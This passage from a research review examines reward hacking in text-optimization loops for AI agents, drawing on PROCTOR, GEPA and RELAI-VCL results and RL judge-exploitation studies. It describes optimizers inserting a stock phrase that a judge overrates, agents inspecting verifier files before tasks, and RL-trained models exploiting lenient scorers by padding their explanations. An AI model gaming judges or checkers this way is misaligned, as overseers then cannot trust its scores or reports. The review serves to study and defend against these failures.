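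The last two entries don't clearly belong in the count. A person, not one of these checks, caught the placeholder rubric. The canary entry seems to describe the early copying that led Wahi to adopt canaries. There was also no comparison loop without the checks, so the counts don't show how much harm the checks prevented.

Wahi's best evidence that the edits generalize is the run on the 100-case suite, where scores rose 11.1 points on the 81 training cases and 10.5 points on the 19 held-out cases. Those gains equal nine training cases and two held-out cases. Rerunning an unchanged suite could move the result by one case, so the match is encouraging but weaker than the percentages make it look. Most of the other held-out sets had only four to eight cases.

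Wahi lists several failures that PROCTOR doesn't solve. Judges may still penalize good work, as in the semicolon case. The scan for tool instructions catches only the phrasings on its list. The Teacher is itself an LLM judge, and it reads drafts written to win its approval. When the Teacher rejects a draft, the Optimizer receives the objections and can revise up to three times, so a later draft may be better or may only be more acceptable to the Teacher.

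The stock phrase could pass every check because adding it takes one short edit, breaks no format and raises the pass rate. Wahi's production report suggests that the frozen holdout detects blatant cases of an optimizer imitating the judge's preferred phrasing. But the holdout can't detect them if the same judge marks the held-out cases. PROCTOR is therefore better protected against leaked answers and broken prompts than against a judge's biases.

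### Keeping earlier gains when new tasks arrive

A company may tune its agent's notes again as new kinds of task appear, and a later edit can undo an earlier gain. Regression control rejects edits that make the agent fail tasks it could already do. PROCTOR's version is weak because it requires only that the total pass rate not fall, so it would accept an edit that fixes two contracts and breaks two others.

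*Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, 2026), which the company RELAI published in July, compares three optimizers on hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. Each optimizer started with the same agent, built on GPT-5.5. GEPA rewrote the prompt, and Meta Harness rewrote the program around the model. RELAI's own optimizer, RELAI-VCL, could change both and was the only one that rejected regressions during the search.

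Each optimizer had 200 rollouts to improve the agent on 12 tasks, then another 200 on those tasks plus 10 new ones. The scores in the table come from two attempts at every task.

| Optimizer | First 12 tasks, after tuning on them (%) | All 22 tasks, before tuning on the new ones (%) | All 22 tasks, after the second round (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5 | 56.8 | 56.8 |
| GEPA | 70.8 | 54.5 | 72.7 |
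| Meta Harness | 66.6 | 68.2 | 59.1 |
| RELAI-VCL | 79.2 | 72.7 | 77.3 |

Only RELAI-VCL both beat the original agent on the larger set before tuning on the new tasks and improved further in the second round. Wang and colleagues conclude that gains compounded only when regression control was part of the search. GEPA's prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 and then to 195, and much of the new text was lessons labeled with the names of particular tasks, which suggests overfitting.

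The differences in the scores are small, however. With two attempts at each of 22 tasks, GEPA fell below the original agent by one attempt out of 44, and RELAI-VCL finished ahead of GEPA by two. The percentages also imply that, on the ten new tasks before any tuning on them, Meta Harness succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts, RELAI-VCL in 13, the original agent in 10, and GEPA in 7.

The experiment didn't include a version of RELAI-VCL without regression control. RELAI-VCL could also change parts of the agent that GEPA couldn't, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of regression control. All three authors work at RELAI and have a commercial interest in the result. The page for Feizi's talk *Continual Learning for AI Agents* says the company's platform places regression checks inside optimization.

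GEPA's prompt included an instruction to inspect a verification script before setting up a web server, and RELAI-VCL's changes made the agent search for tests and verifier files. If the agent could read those files, part of the improvement may have come from learning what the checker tests. Repeating the evaluation with the files hidden would show how much.

Regression control can even protect an exploit when the scorer is flawed. Deleting the stock phrase would turn some of the contract agent's passes into failures, so a strict rule against regressions would block the deletion.

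### Auditing a scorer before optimizing

A company can look for weaknesses in its scorer before it optimizes anything. Average accuracy is a poor guide, because a scorer can agree with reference labels on typical examples and still make a rare kind of mistake that an optimizer finds. Two papers from November 2026 tested other ways to predict this problem, both in RL.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combined how often a model produces a faulty kind of answer with how often the judge accepts it. The faulty answers included a lone opening brace and the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them. If a model writes N responses per training step, a pattern's exposure is

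N × (share of responses with the pattern) × (share of those that the judge accepts)

If 4% of the 256 responses in each step merely claim to be correct and the judge accepts half of them, the model receives about five undeserved rewards per step.

Lyu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, against seven judges in 36 main runs. The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 runs, and each time it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The pattern that the judge accepted most readily came first in only 6 of those 12. The judges' accuracy was misleading. On hard problems, the model exploited the more accurate of two related judges in all three runs, but the less accurate judge in only one.

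Before the experiment, these patterns appeared in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so the researchers first fine-tuned the model to produce them more often. Exposure predicted only the first exploit. In several runs, the model later switched to a pattern that the judge accepted more often.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, audited the scorer without looking at the model. They used rules that allow or block requests based on ten features, such as the user's role. A program could check all 124,416 combinations of feature values, so they knew exactly which features mattered to each decision. They then used scorers with different flaws to train models to explain the decisions.

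Their main measure, selection error, is how often a scorer prefers the worse of two explanations. It is 0 for a perfect scorer and 0.5 for a coin flip. They also recorded whether each scorer's marks were too high or too low on average. These two measurements, along with a short pilot of how often the rewards became uniform, predicted what kind of problem would appear:

- One scorer gave credit for naming enough features to settle the decision, with no penalty for irrelevant ones. It was too generous and had a selection error of 0.208. The model learned to pad its explanations, and their true quality fell from 0.731 to 0.667 while the scorer's mark reached 0.940.
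- Another scorer checked only the final decision and had a selection error of 0.504. Nearly every response soon earned full marks, which left 137 of 150 training steps with nothing to learn from.
- An LLM judge had a selection error of 0.090 and marked slightly too low. Training against it did no measurable harm.

The audit didn't predict how much harm the padding scorer would do. In ten further runs with different models and settings, the scorer always did some harm, but less than half as much as in the original experiment. In three of those runs, the harm was small enough to be noise.

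Neither paper optimized text. Selection error is the easier measure to adapt, because GEPA also uses scores to choose between alternatives. The contract company could ask its lawyers to rank pairs of reviews and check how often the judge disagrees with them. It is hard to choose pairs that resemble what the optimized notes will produce, such as reviews full of legal jargon, before anyone has seen those notes.

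Exposure would need a new definition for text, because a rewriting model may infer an exploit that the agent has never used. A reasonable one would multiply three rates: how often the rewriting model suggests the exploit, how often the frozen agent follows the suggestion, and how often the judge then passes bad work.

Researchers could measure these rates, record a prediction, run GEPA or ACE against several flawed judges, and have the results marked independently. The measure would be useful if it identified the exploits that entered the notes more accurately than the judge's acceptance rate alone. The test should include flaws that nobody planted, because both RL experiments relied on deliberately altered models or scorers.

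### Judge panels, early stopping and Pareto selection

Nobody appears to have directly tested any of these three measures against reward hacking in a text-optimization loop. Biddulph and Carroll tested deleting exploits from GEPA's finished prompts, but that repairs the text after the search instead of guiding the search.

A panel of judges makes it harder to gain marks by pleasing just one of them, but averaging doesn't remove the errors they share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a formula for how many independent judges a panel is worth. If J judges make errors of equal size with an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth

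J / [1 + (J − 1)ρ]

Four judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.55 provide about as much information as 1.5 independent judges, and Afrin and Shihab measured roughly the same figure for real panels of four. Disagreement between judges can't reveal the error they share. If every judge overrates a stock phrase by the same amount, their marks will agree, and Afrin and Shihab prove that the marks alone can't distinguish this error from better work.

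In one experiment, judges picked the best of 32 answers to each of 120 grade-school math problems. Five judges together picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). The panel also overrated its chosen answers less than single judges did. No method of weighting the judges clearly beat a plain average.

That experiment chose among finished answers and did not revise any notes. Elganayni and colleagues ran the closest test for text when they tried the combined score on their legal prompts, but they did not measure whether it prevented hacking.

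Early stopping can limit overfitting, and it wouldn't have hurt ACE's playbook for financial labels. To limit reward hacking, the stopping rule has to use something other than the score being optimized. PROCTOR stops when the training pass rate hasn't improved for three iterations, but the stock phrase could be in the notes long before that. In the RL experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, the researchers could have used the separate medical test to decide when to stop. A text loop could similarly monitor a small set of reviews marked by lawyers.

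GEPA's Pareto selection keeps a variety of prompts in the pool. Agrawal and colleagues tested its effect on performance, but not on hacking. It is unlikely to keep exploits out, because a phrase that gains extra marks on many validation contracts makes its prompt one of the best on those contracts, and GEPA will then choose that prompt as a parent more often. GEPA also learned the planted exploits in Biddulph and Carroll's experiments. The variety could still help afterwards, because the pool may contain good prompts without the exploit, and the company could score these again with a better judge.
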